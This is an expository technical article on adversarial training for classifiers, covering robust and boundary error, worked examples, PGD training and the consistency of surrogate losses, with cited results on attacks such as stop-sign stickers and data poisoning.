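# Adversarial training with clean training data and perturbed test inputs: the robust-error objective and how it generalises

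## The setting: clean training data and perturbed test inputs

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that its predictions stay accurate when somebody deliberately alters the inputs. The model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a learning algorithm sets using examples, such as photographs paired with the names of the things in them. Ordinarily, the fitted model then receives new inputs from the same source as the examples. In the adversarial setting, an opponent first studies the fitted model and then changes each new input by a limited amount before the model receives it. The opponent does not alter the training examples, which are therefore called clean.

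An adversarial example is an altered input that produces a wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the usual illustration, in which a network labels a picture of a panda correctly but gives a different answer for a second picture that people cannot tell from the first.

Much of the theory turns on who moves when, so the order of events is worth fixing exactly.

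1. The learner (the person or program doing the fitting) receives n pairs (x, y), each an input with its label, all independent draws from one distribution D.
2. The learner fits the parameters θ and commits to the model f_θ.
3. The adversary examines f_θ.
4. A new pair (x, y) arrives from D. The adversary swaps x for some x′ from a set of permitted alterations and leaves y alone.
5. The model outputs f_θ(x′), and y decides whether that output counts as right.

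The adversary chooses the perturbation last and with full knowledge, which is a pessimistic assumption because real attackers often know less. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) distinguish attackers who know the trained parameters from those who know only the type of model or can only send queries and observe the outputs. Assuming full knowledge gives an upper bound on the damage that any of these attackers can do.

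A stop sign with stickers on it is a good example of a perturbed test input. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) built sign classifiers with accuracies of 91% and 95.7% on unperturbed images, then computed where to put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that they would pass for ordinary graffiti. The target classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45". The attack worked on every image taken in the laboratory and on 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The researchers had built these classifiers themselves, and commercial systems are harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function of a particular system, but overall success rates were much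 lower than the academic results had suggested, possibly because commercial systems commonly keep a detected sign in memory.

### Perturbation sets and the errors they define

The perturbation set of x, written A(x), is the collection of altered versions of x from which the adversary may choose. Its shape depends on the application. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first published in 2013) studies PDF files that may carry malicious code. An attacker can add content to such a file but cannot feasibly remove any, so the set contains only versions with added content. For a photograph, the set might contain every version with a small black square somewhere on it.

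Most theory uses a ball around x, the set of all x′ = x + δ where δ has size at most ε in some norm. The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ ball limits the largest absolute value of any coordinate. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03 allows every pixel to change by up to 0.03 at once, while an ℓ2 ball of the same radius allows one pixel to change by 0.03 or all of them to change by far less. Neither norm models human vision well, but both are popular because they define the adversary's power exactly and anyone can reproduce them.

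A loss ℓ(prediction, y) scores a single prediction. For classification the natural choice is the zero–one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The standard error is its expected value on unaltered inputs, which is simply the probability of a mistake:

R_std(f) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The robust error replaces each input by the worst member of its perturbation set:

R_rob(f) = E_(x,y)∼D [ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

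Under zero–one loss, the maximum equals 1 if any permitted perturbation produces a wrong label. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, write the formula this way for a general perturbation set. The test radius ε_test in their formula can differ from the radius ε_train used in training.

An input can contribute to the robust error in two ways. Either the model gets it wrong as it stands, or the model gets it right and some alteration spoils the answer. The probability of the second event is the boundary error:

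R_bdy(f) = P[ f(x) = y, and f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in A(x) ]

The two events cannot happen together, and together they cover every failure, so R_rob = R_std + R_bdy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced this decomposition in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, where they called the standard error "natural error".

We can compute all three using five points on a line. Suppose the distribution puts probability 1/5 on each point, the classifier predicts +1 when x is above 0 and −1 otherwise, and the adversary may move a point by up to 0.5 in either direction.

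| Input | Label | Prediction | Interval within reach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | −1 | −2.5 to −1.5 | right throughout |
| −0.4 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 to 0.1 | right, but the adversary can flip it |
| 0.3 | +1 | +1 | −0.2 to 0.8 | right, but the adversary can flip it |
| 0.8 | −1 | +1 | 0.3 to 1.3 | wrong already |
| 1.5 | +1 | +1 | 1.0 to 2.0 | right throughout |

The standard error is 1/5, the boundary error 2/5 and the robust error 3/5. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.2 changes no predictions on the unaltered points, so the standard error is still 1/5. But a perturbation can move the point at −0.4 only as far as 0.1, which no longer crosses the threshold, so the robust error falls to 2/5. Standard error alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the second threshold.

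No classifier can achieve a robust error below 2/5 on these five points. The intervals around −0.4 and 0.3 overlap and the two points have different labels, so whichever label a classifier gives to the overlap, the adversary can move one of the two points there and have it misclassified. The same is true of 0.8 and 1.5. A sufficiently flexible classifier could still label all five unperturbed points correctly, so the lowest attainable standard error is zero.

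Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example of this conflict. They take inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and divide the interval into stripes of width ε with alternating labels. The classifier that follows the stripes makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs, but every input lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that labels every input "positive" has a standard error of 1/2, and its robust error is also 1/2 because altering an input never changes its answer.

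### Many coordinates and the dual norm

In one dimension, the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls of a given radius are the same interval, but in many dimensions they differ greatly. A linear classifier shows this simply. Its prediction is the sign of the score w·x + b, a weighted sum of the coordinates of x plus a constant. Changing x by δ changes the score by w·δ, and the largest change that a δ of norm one can cause is the dual norm of w.

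The largest change in w·x that a perturbation δ of size at most 1 can cause is the dual norm of w. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each coordinate of δ can move by one unit independently, so the adversary gives each the sign of the matching weight, and the change is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the ℓ1 norm. Under an ℓ2 limit, the best δ points along w, and the change is the ℓ2 norm of w. In general, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. A limit of ε multiplies the largest change by ε. The distance from x to the decision boundary is therefore |w·x + b| divided by the dual norm of w (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

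If a linear classifier gives each pixel of a 10,000-pixel picture a weight of 0.01, its weight vector w has Euclidean length 1 and ℓ1 norm 100. An ℓ2 perturbation of radius 0.03 then moves the score by at most 0.03, while an ℓ∞ perturbation of the same radius can move it by 3. If the unaltered picture has a score of 2, changing every pixel by just over 0.02 can reverse the classification, although no single pixel has much effect. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this additive effect is the main reason neural networks are vulnerable, because networks are not linear functions but behave linearly enough for many tiny changes to add up.

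### Why clean examples are informative about perturbed tests

It may seem odd that a learner who has never seen an altered input could prepare for one. The formula for the robust error explains it. The expectation runs over pairs (x, y) from D, the same distribution that produced the training examples, and the adversary appears only inside the brackets. Define the robust loss of a model at a clean pair as

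g_θ(x, y) = max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y).

Once the perturbation set is known, g_θ is a function of the clean pair, so the learner can evaluate it by searching A(x) and needs no record of past attacks. The average of g_θ over clean examples therefore estimates the robust error, just as the fraction of mistakes on clean examples estimates the standard classification error. If a classifier chosen before the sample is drawn has a robust error of 30%, a sample of 1,000 clean examples will typically give an estimate within about 1.5 percentage points of the true value. Adversarial training chooses θ to make this average small on the training set.

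That argument depends on three conditions. First, the learner must know A(x), or at least a set that contains it. An estimate made for small changes in brightness doesn't measure robustness to rotations. Second, the search must find the worst x′, or it will underestimate the loss. Third, the model must be chosen independently of the examples for the estimate to be unbiased, and a model fitted to those examples doesn't meet this condition.

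Taking the expectation over clean data also limits what robustness requires. As Zhao points out, the model needs to be stable around typical data, but its behaviour does not matter in parts of the input space that neither D nor the adversary reaches.

### Noise, shifted distributions and poisoned data

Random noise also alters test inputs, but it does not depend on the model. The error rate under noise is an average over possible alterations, while the robust error is measured on the worst one. In the 10,000-pixel example, suppose each pixel randomly goes up or down by 0.03. Most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03, a hundredth of what an adversary achieves with changes of the same size. A model can therefore be nearly immune to noise and still fail completely under attack. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*,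 found their perturbations by maximising the network's prediction error. They also found that the same perturbation could fool a second network trained on a different subset of the data, which is evidence against the idea that these perturbations exploit accidents of one training run.

When the whole test distribution shifts, new inputs come from some other distribution Q. For example, a sign classifier fitted to summer photographs might have to work in winter. The shift doesn't require an adversary, though some theories let one choose Q from a neighbourhood of D. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, explain that in the shift model a new input comes with its own appropriate label, whereas under a perturbation attack the label still belongs to the original x after the adversary has moved the input. The two settings are nevertheless closely related.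 Several researchers have proved that the loss under ball-shaped perturbations is never larger than the worst loss over a suitable neighbourhood of distributions, where distance between distributions measures how far probability has to move to turn one into the other.

In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker changes the training data before the learner sees them, and the test inputs may be ordinary. Zhao notes that a defence against one kind of attack may not help against the other, since adversarial training can make a classifier robust to small changes in its inputs without detecting a hidden trigger planted in the training set.

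An attacker may be able to perturb both the training and the test inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* that slight changes to the training inputs, with every label left correct, can stop adversarial training from delivering robustness at test time. The attacker shifts each training input towards its own label, which makes weak and fragile features look more dependable than they are. In a simple statistical model, adversarial training whose radius matches the test radius then returns the same fragile classifier that standard training would have produced. Shifting inputs away from their labels does not cause this harm in that model.

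Adversarial training can compensate for altered training data by using a larger radius. If the attacker has moved a training input by at most ε, the ball of radius 2ε around the altered input contains the ball of radius ε around the original. Training with radius 2ε therefore covers everything the adversary can do at test time, but Tao and colleagues got the best results in their experiments with a radius of about 1.5 to 1.75 times ε. Clean data need no such enlargement for coverage, so the assumption that nobody has altered the training set matters.

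### From spam filters to the "future X-attack"

The practical problem began with email. *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes an arms race in which spammers added common English words and nonsense to their messages to get past filters that treated each word as evidence. Biggio and Roli date the first research on such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a message past a linear filter while keeping it readable.

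The mathematics came from robust optimisation, which looks for decisions that hold up under the worst value of an uncertain quantity within a given set. It goes back to the worst-case decision theory of the 1950s and was a mature discipline by the 2000s. Some researchers treated learner and attacker as players with exactly opposed aims, which gives a min–max problem. Biggio and colleagues mentioned this approach in 2013 but thought real constraints were too complicated for the game-theoretic models of the day. They studied the attacker's half of the problem, in which the attacker starts from a malicious sample and uses gradient descent to lower the classifier's score while staying within a maximum distance of the starting point. Their attacker knows the trained model and cannot change the training data, so events follow the order given above.

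Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in deep image networks in December 2013. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a fast way to generate the perturbations and trained a network on them. Interest then grew so quickly, and focused so heavily on deep networks, that Biggio and Roli listed a mistaken belief about when the field began as its primary misconception.

The statisticians Peng and Yang recently named this setting a "future X-attack". X is the usual symbol in statistics for the input, and the attack perturbs inputs that arrive after the model is fitted. Peng and Yang (2026) use the term again in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*.

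### Observed label or true function

Regression also involves a choice that the classification formulas don't show. The label is a number, and the usual model is y = f*(x) + ξ, where f* is the true regression function (the average label at each input) and ξ is noise. One can measure the error of a prediction f(x′) against the observed y, as most work on neural networks does, or against f*(x), as Peng and Yang do.

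Whether error is measured against the true function or the observed label determines what the adversary knows. Suppose that f*(x) = 2x, that the label y is f*(x) plus noise of +1 or −1 with equal probability, that the learner has found f* exactly, and that the adversary may move x by 0.5. The worst squared error against the true function is 1, because the prediction moves by at most 1. An adversary who sees y can always move the prediction in the direction opposite to the noise, which makes the gap 2 and the squared error 4. An adversary who has to choose before seeing y gets an expected squared error of only 2, and subtracting the unavoidable noise of 1 leaves the same error as against the true function. Peng and Yang favour measuring against the true function partly because the attacker does not know the future label in most applications. For absolute error, they show that the worst case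 against the observed label exceeds the worst case against the true function by at most the average size of the noise, so a procedure that controls the error against the true function also largely controls the error against the label.

Both conventions hold the target fixed at the original x, so in the example even a perfect estimate of f* has an error of 1. In the striped example of Zhang and colleagues, the classifier with a robust error of 1 labels every altered input correctly, but the formula compares its answers with the label of the original input. Fixing the target is reasonable for a stop sign, which is still a stop sign with stickers on it, but much less so when the alteration turns the input into something else. Clarysse and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing only perturbations that preserve the true label, so the true classifier has the same error with an adversary as without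 one.

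## Why minimising the worst-case training loss is the natural way to fit the parameters

The distribution D is unknown, so the learner averages over the n training examples instead, which statisticians call the plug-in principle. Adversarial training applies this principle to the robust error, just as standard training applies it to the standard error.

| Test inputs | What the learner wants to be small | What the learner minimises |
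|---|---|---|
| unaltered | E[ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) ] | (1/n) Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i) |
| perturbed | E[ max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y) ] | (1/n) Σ_i max over x′ in A(x_i) of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y_i) |

The two rows differ only in the maximum, which is in the training objective because it is in the test criterion. Other changes to the training inputs suit other criteria. The training loss on inputs with random noise estimates the average loss under noise, and the training loss on a fixed collection of old attacks estimates the loss against an adversary who has never seen the new model.

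Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) credit three papers from 2015 with first writing down this min–max problem for adversarial examples, but their own paper, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, became the usual reference for it.

Besides D being unknown, the zero–one loss makes the minimisation non-convex, as *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) points out. Learners therefore minimise a surrogate loss. For labels +1 and −1, a common choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). With more classes it becomes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class.

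### An example in which standard training misses the target

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is x = yμ + z, where z is independent standard normal noise in each of 101 coordinates. The first coordinate of μ is 1 and the other hundred are 0.1. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.15, and the classifier predicts the sign of w·x.

The prediction is right when the margin y(w·x) is positive. On unaltered inputs the margin equals w·μ plus normal noise with standard deviation ‖w‖2. An ℓ∞ adversary can lower it by ε times the dual norm of w, which is ‖w‖1, and always does so. The worst-case margin is therefore w·μ − ε‖w‖1 plus the same noise, and the probability that it falls below zero is

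R_rob(w) = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖1) / ‖w‖2 ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. Setting ε = 0 gives the standard error.

| Weights | w·μ | ‖w‖1 | ‖w‖2 | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = μ | 2 | 11 | 1.41 | Φ(−1.41), about 8% | Φ(−0.25), about 40% |
| first coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 1 | Φ(−1), about 16% | Φ(−0.85), about 20% |

With unlimited data, standard training with the logistic loss gives a classifier with weights proportional to μ, and no other classifier does better on unaltered inputs. Half of its average margin comes from the first coordinate and half from the hundred weak coordinates together. But the adversary can shift each weak coordinate by more than its mean, which changes their combined contribution from +1 to −0.5.

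Adversarial training with unlimited data returns the classifier that uses only the first coordinate. For a given length of w, the noise in the margin is the same in every direction, so every decreasing loss is lowest on average in the direction that maximises w·μ − ε‖w‖1. A weak coordinate with weight w_j adds at most 0.1|w_j| − 0.15|w_j| to this quantity, which is negative unless w_j is zero.

No classifier can get its robust error below about 20% here. The adversary can move the first coordinate by 0.15 and each of the weak coordinates by 0.1, always towards the opposite class. The weak coordinates then carry no information about the label, and the first has a mean of 0.85 or −0.85, depending on the class. The best classifier for such data errs with probability Φ(−0.85) ≈ 0.198.

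The robust error of standard training is therefore 20 percentage points above the lowest attainable, and more data does not help, because standard training converges to the minimiser of a different criterion. How much the two criteria differ depends on the perturbation set. Under an ℓ2 limit, the dual norm is ‖w‖2, the robust error becomes Φ(−(w·μ/‖w‖2 − ε)), and w = μ minimises the error with or without an adversary.

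Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, proved a corresponding result for a two-layer convolutional network. In their model, a few patches of each input carry a strong feature of the class and many carry a weak one. Small perturbations can erase the weak features but not the strong ones. A network trained by gradient descent on clean examples mainly learns the weak features. Training on perturbed examples suppresses these and helps the network learn the strong ones. Li and Li saw the same pattern in experiments on three real-image datasets.

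### From training loss to test loss

Minimising an average over the sample is only useful if the minimiser also does well on D. Write R(θ) for the expected robust loss and R̂(θ) for its average over the training examples. Let θ* minimise R over all the parameter values that the learner considers, and let θ̂ be the fitted parameters, whose training loss R̂(θ̂) is within τ of the lowest possible. The excess loss of θ̂ splits into three differences:

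R(θ̂) − R(θ*) = [R(θ̂) − R̂(θ̂)] + [R̂(θ̂) − R̂(θ*)] + [R̂(θ*) − R(θ*)].

The middle bracket is at most τ, because θ* cannot have a lower training loss than the minimum. Each of the outer brackets compares test loss with training loss at a single parameter value, so neither exceeds the largest such gap, in absolute value, over all the parameter values considered. Hence

R(θ̂) − R(θ*) ≤ 2 · max over θ of |R(θ) − R̂(θ)| + τ.

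The excess robust loss is at most twice the largest robust generalisation gap plus the optimisation error. If no classifier in the class has a gap above 3 percentage points and the optimiser comes within 1 point of the minimum training loss, the fitted classifier's robust loss is within 7 points of the best in its class. The bound uses the largest gap over the class because θ̂ depends on the training examples, which makes its training loss an underestimate of its robust loss. Separate bounds describe how quickly this gap shrinks as n grows.

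The inequality also holds for standard training, with standard loss in both places, but then it bounds only the excess standard loss. In the Gaussian example, the excess standard loss goes to zero while the excess robust error stays at 20 points.

The comparison is always with the best classifier available to the learner, which may itself be poor. The argument also rests on four assumptions:

- The unaltered test inputs come from the same distribution as the training examples.
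- The perturbation set in training matches the one at test time. In the Gaussian example, training with a radius of 0.05 leaves some weight on the weak coordinates and gives a robust error of about 30% at the test radius of 0.15.
- The inner maximisation finds the worst perturbation, or nearly. If the search falls short of the true maximum by at most κ on every example, the right-hand side of the inequality grows by at most κ.
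- A small robust surrogate loss implies a small robust error. The inequality applies to whichever loss appears in R and R̂, so if that is the logistic loss, it says nothing directly about the number of mistakes.

### How the training runs

The usual algorithm alternates between a search over inputs and a step on the parameters.

1. Draw a small batch of training examples.
2. For each example, start from a random point in the perturbation set.
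3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, move every coordinate by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and project the result back into the perturbation set. Do this k times.
4. Hold the perturbed inputs fixed, compute the gradient of their average loss with respect to θ, and take a small step against it.
5. Return to step 1, computing new perturbations against the new parameters.

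In symbols, the move in step 3 is x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇_x′ ℓ(f_θ(x′), y)) ), where Π is the projection. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. Most papers call this procedure projected gradient descent (PGD), although it performs gradient ascent on the loss. The earlier attack by Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε from the original input. For a linear score, that step already gives the worst perturbation. A network may need several steps, and each step requires another forward and backward pass, so training with k steps takes about k + 1 times as long as standard training.

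Step 4 ignores something. The worst perturbation depends on θ, so a change in θ affects the loss directly and also by changing which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from the 1960s, justifies leaving out the indirect effect. Let L(θ, δ) be the loss when the adversary adds δ, and let M(θ) be its maximum over the permitted δ. If the permitted set is closed and bounded, and the gradient of L in θ varies continuously with θ and δ, then M changes in a direction h at the rate

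M′(θ; h) = max over all worst-case δ* of h·∇_θ L(θ, δ*).

When only one δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of M is ∇_θ L(θ, δ*), which is what step 4 computes. This is because δ* already maximises the loss, so a small change to it cannot increase the loss to first order.

When several perturbations tie for worst, a step against the gradient at one of them may not lower M, even if that gradient is nonzero. Mądry and colleagues incorrectly stated as a corollary that it always does. Cevher (2023), in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*, gives the counterexample M(θ) = max over δ in [−1, 1] of θδ, which equals |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and stepping against it makes θ negative and |θ| larger. The corollary's proof showed that M rises along the gradient, but at a kink a function can rise in both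 directions.

Latorre et al. made this correction in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, where they also built a method that uses many maximisers to find a direction in which the loss actually falls. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the method gained robustness faster than PGD training early on. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, two standard components, and Latorre et al. had no theory to explain why. Cevher remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

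Ties arise even in the Gaussian example. The robust classifier gives a hundred coordinates zero weight, so the adversary can change those coordinates without affecting the loss. The term ε‖w‖1 has a kink at those zero weights, just as |θ| does at zero. Ties do little harm with a linear model and a convex loss, because the robust loss is still convex in w and the gradient at any worst perturbation is a subgradient, the slope of a line that touches the function and never rises above it. Subgradient steps that shrink suitably over time converge to the minimum even though single steps can increase the loss, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

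Small parameter steps also matter. Suppose the learner repeatedly perturbs the whole Gaussian data set against the current classifier and refits completely to the result. Against w = μ, the adversary moves the mean of each weak coordinate from 0.1 to −0.05, so the refitted classifier gives these coordinates negative weights. The adversary then moves the means to 0.25 instead, and refitting makes the weights positive again. From then on the procedure alternates between two classifiers with robust errors of about 70% and 58%, and never approaches the attainable 20%. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, proved that alternating best responses can fail to converge even for linear classifiers on data of this general kind. In their model, the game between learner and adversary still has a unique equilibrium,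 where the classifier is robust.

### How good the inner search has to be

A network's loss is not a concave function of its input, so gradient ascent may stop at a perturbation that is far from the worst. According to *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), this can spoil both the estimate of the loss and the parameter step. The paper describes a case in which the parameter gradient is zero at a suboptimal perturbation, so training stops even though the robust loss could still fall.

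Mądry and colleagues examined the problem by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the perturbation set for each of several test images. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were close together and had no extreme outliers. This makes it unlikely that a gradient-based attacker would find a perturbation with a much higher loss, though it cannot rule out isolated high-loss points that are hard to reach.

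Their results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, show the effect of a weak search. The radius was 8 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, and the figures are accuracies on test images for the larger of their two networks.

| Training | Unaltered | One-step FGSM attack | 20-step PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| on FGSM perturbations | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
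| on PGD perturbations | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM perturbations classified FGSM examples more accurately than unaltered images, but failed completely against PGD. According to Mądry and colleagues, the one-step search produces such a narrow range of perturbations that the network overfits to them. For this network, κ in the inequality above was very large.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, PGD training at a radius of 0.3 (with pixel values from 0 to 1) gave 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues ran. These were landmark results in 2018, but later methods have improved on them.

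The PGD-trained networks reached 100% accuracy on perturbed training images in both datasets. So on CIFAR-10, as far as PGD could measure, the optimiser had succeeded, and the 54% robust error on test images was entirely generalisation gap.

How close to the maximum a particular search has come is measurable. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed the quantity

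c(x′) = ε‖∇‖1 − (x′ − x)·∇,

where ∇ is the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input x′. It is the most that the adversary could still gain by moving elsewhere in the ball if the loss were linear, and it reaches zero at a local maximum. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, models that had trained on perturbations with lower values of c towards the end were more robust. Early in training, precision did not help. Replacing PGD by the much weaker FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes through the data improved the final robustness, so the best schedule is not simply the most accurate search at every step.

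### Whether the surrogate leads to the right classifier

The adversary and the learner both use the surrogate loss to guide their search. With two classes, this does not mislead the adversary, because the logistic loss is largest exactly where the margin is smallest. With more classes it can, as Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) showed in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. Suppose there are four classes, the first of which is correct. One permitted perturbation gives them probabilities of 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, and another gives 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0. Only the second perturbation causes a mistake, but its cross-entropy is 0.71, against 1.35 for the other. An adversary who maximises cross-entropy will therefore choose the harmless perturbation.

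Robey and colleagues conclude that the adversary and the learner need different objectives. Their adversary takes each wrong class in turn, maximises its score minus the score of the right class, and keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If even this difference is negative, no permitted perturbation causes a mistake. The learner still minimises cross-entropy, which is reasonable because cross-entropy is an upper bound on the zero–one loss, up to a constant factor. On CIFAR-10, Cevher's slides report accuracies under a strong attack of about 45% for this method and 44% for ordinary PGD training. Robey and colleagues' method needs more computation because it runs a separate search for each wrong class. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, likewise had the adversary maximise a lower bound on the zero–one loss, which let them prove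 that the inner search converges for two-layer networks.

A deeper objection is that no convex surrogate loss is consistent for every distribution when inputs are adversarially perturbed, even with two classes, unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A surrogate is consistent if driving its expected value to the minimum always drives the classification error to its minimum too. In standard training, a convex loss φ of the margin is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, which covers the logistic loss and most others in use.

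A simple example is enough for the proof, given here in the form used in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023). Suppose both classes have the same uniform distribution over a ball, and the adversary can move any point of the ball to any other. Both labels are then equally likely at every point, and a classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of 1/2, the lowest possible. A classifier whose score is 0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else has a robust error of 1, because the adversary can always reach a score with the wrong sign. Yet its robust logistic loss is 0.698, close to the minimum of 0.693, and tends to that minimum as the scores shrink towards zero.

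Convexity causes the problem because, when both labels are equally likely, a convex loss is lowest on average at a score of zero. This is harmless without an adversary, since either sign is right half the time, but if the score stays near zero and changes sign within the perturbation set, an adversary can make it wrong every time.

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao and colleagues, 2020) showed that convex losses fail a pointwise version of consistency, called calibration, for linear models. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness* (Awasthi and colleagues, 2021) extended this result to neural networks. In *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues objected that this earlier work counted a score of exactly zero as a mistake for both labels, which can lead to inaccurate results. Using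 the ordinary convention, they proved that no convex loss is calibrated or consistent under attack.

Frank and Niles-Weed then found the exact condition. A loss φ is consistent under attack for every distribution if and only if some score α satisfies

½[φ(α) + φ(−α)] < φ(0).

In other words, when the two labels are equally likely, predicting one of them must give a lower expected loss than a score of zero. The ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at margin ρ, meets this condition because the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) at α = ρ is 1/2, while φ(0) = 1. The sigmoid 1/(1 + exp(α − τ)) also meets it when the shift τ is positive, but not when τ = 0. However, losses that meet the condition are non-convex, which makes them harder to minimise, and the reason for using a surrogate was to make minimisation easier.

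How much this matters depends on whether real distributions resemble the counterexample. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that, for a distribution with a probability density, a standard convex loss is consistent under attack exactly when the classifier with the lowest robust error is essentially unique. Essentially unique here means that any two optimal classifiers differ only where relabelling points leaves the robust error unchanged.

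For two equally likely normal distributions on a line with equal variances, this holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. In the Gaussian example, the first coordinate has means at 1 and −1, so it easily meets the condition at radius 0.15. A weak coordinate on its own, with means at 0.1 and −0.1, does not meet it. The adversary can then make the two classes identical, so always answering +1 and always answering −1 are both optimal, but mixtures of the two can be much worse. The logistic loss still finds the best classifier in the full example because the first coordinate keeps the classes apart.

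Convex losses therefore fail when the adversary can make both labels equally likely over part of the input space, which Frank regards as atypical. But Frank cites a distribution for which the best classifier under attack is not unique at any positive perturbation radius, even though the best classifier for unaltered inputs is unique. There is still no general method for checking uniqueness in more than one dimension.

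Consistency alone gives no rate, so a small excess surrogate loss might still leave a large excess error. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gave the first rates for the losses that adversarial training commonly uses. If the probability of each label stays at least a fixed distance from 1/2 even under the best attack, the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess robust surrogate loss. Without that condition, the bound for a convex loss depends on the data distribution.

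### TRADES and distributionally robust optimisation

The plug-in argument picks out an objective once the test criterion is fixed, but successful methods minimise other things. The best-known is TRADES, by Zhang and colleagues, who built it on their split of robust error into standard error and boundary error. For a loss φ that compares two values, it minimises the sample version of

T(f) = E[ φ(f(x), y) + (1/t) · max over x′ in A(x) of φ(f(x′), f(x)) ].

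The first term is the ordinary loss, and the second penalises any change in the prediction within the perturbation set, whether or not the prediction was right. A smaller t puts more emphasis on stability.

For squared loss, Peng and Yang proved in 2025 that this hardly changes the target. Their robust risk R measures a prediction f(x′) against the true function f*(x), and T includes the unavoidable noise variance σ². With t = 1, and provided that the adversary may also leave x alone,

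(T − σ²)/5 ≤ R ≤ 2(T − σ²).

To prove this, let a be the error of the unperturbed prediction at a given x, |f(x) − f*(x)|. Over perturbed inputs x′, let b be the largest change |f(x′) − f(x)| and s the largest error |f(x′) − f*(x)|. Then R is the average of s², and T − σ² is the average of a² + b². Since s ≤ a + b, s² is at most 2(a² + b²). Conversely, a ≤ s because x itself is in the perturbation set, and b ≤ s + a ≤ 2s, so a² + b² ≤ 5s².

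If an estimator makes either quantity go to zero as the sample grows, the other therefore goes to zero at the same rate. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of ten, so the two objectives can rank two particular models differently. The result also covers only squared loss, and TRADES is mostly a method for classifiers.

Peng and Yang describe adversarial training as a special case of distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the worst expected loss over all distributions Q within some distance of the observed one. The two coincide under the Wasserstein-∞ distance, where Q is within ε of the training sample if we can produce it by moving every example by at most ε and keeping the labels. In the worst such Q, each example sits at the point in its ε-ball where the loss is highest, so the expected loss under Q is the adversarial training objective.

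This view also explains why no classifier could get below 20% robust error in the Gaussian example. Frank and Niles-Weed, building on earlier work by Pydi and Jog, use a minimax theorem, which states that the lowest robust error any classifier can reach equals the highest error an adversary can force by moving the two classes before seeing the classifier. In the example, the adversary's best move was to shift the first coordinate by 0.15 and cancel the weak ones.

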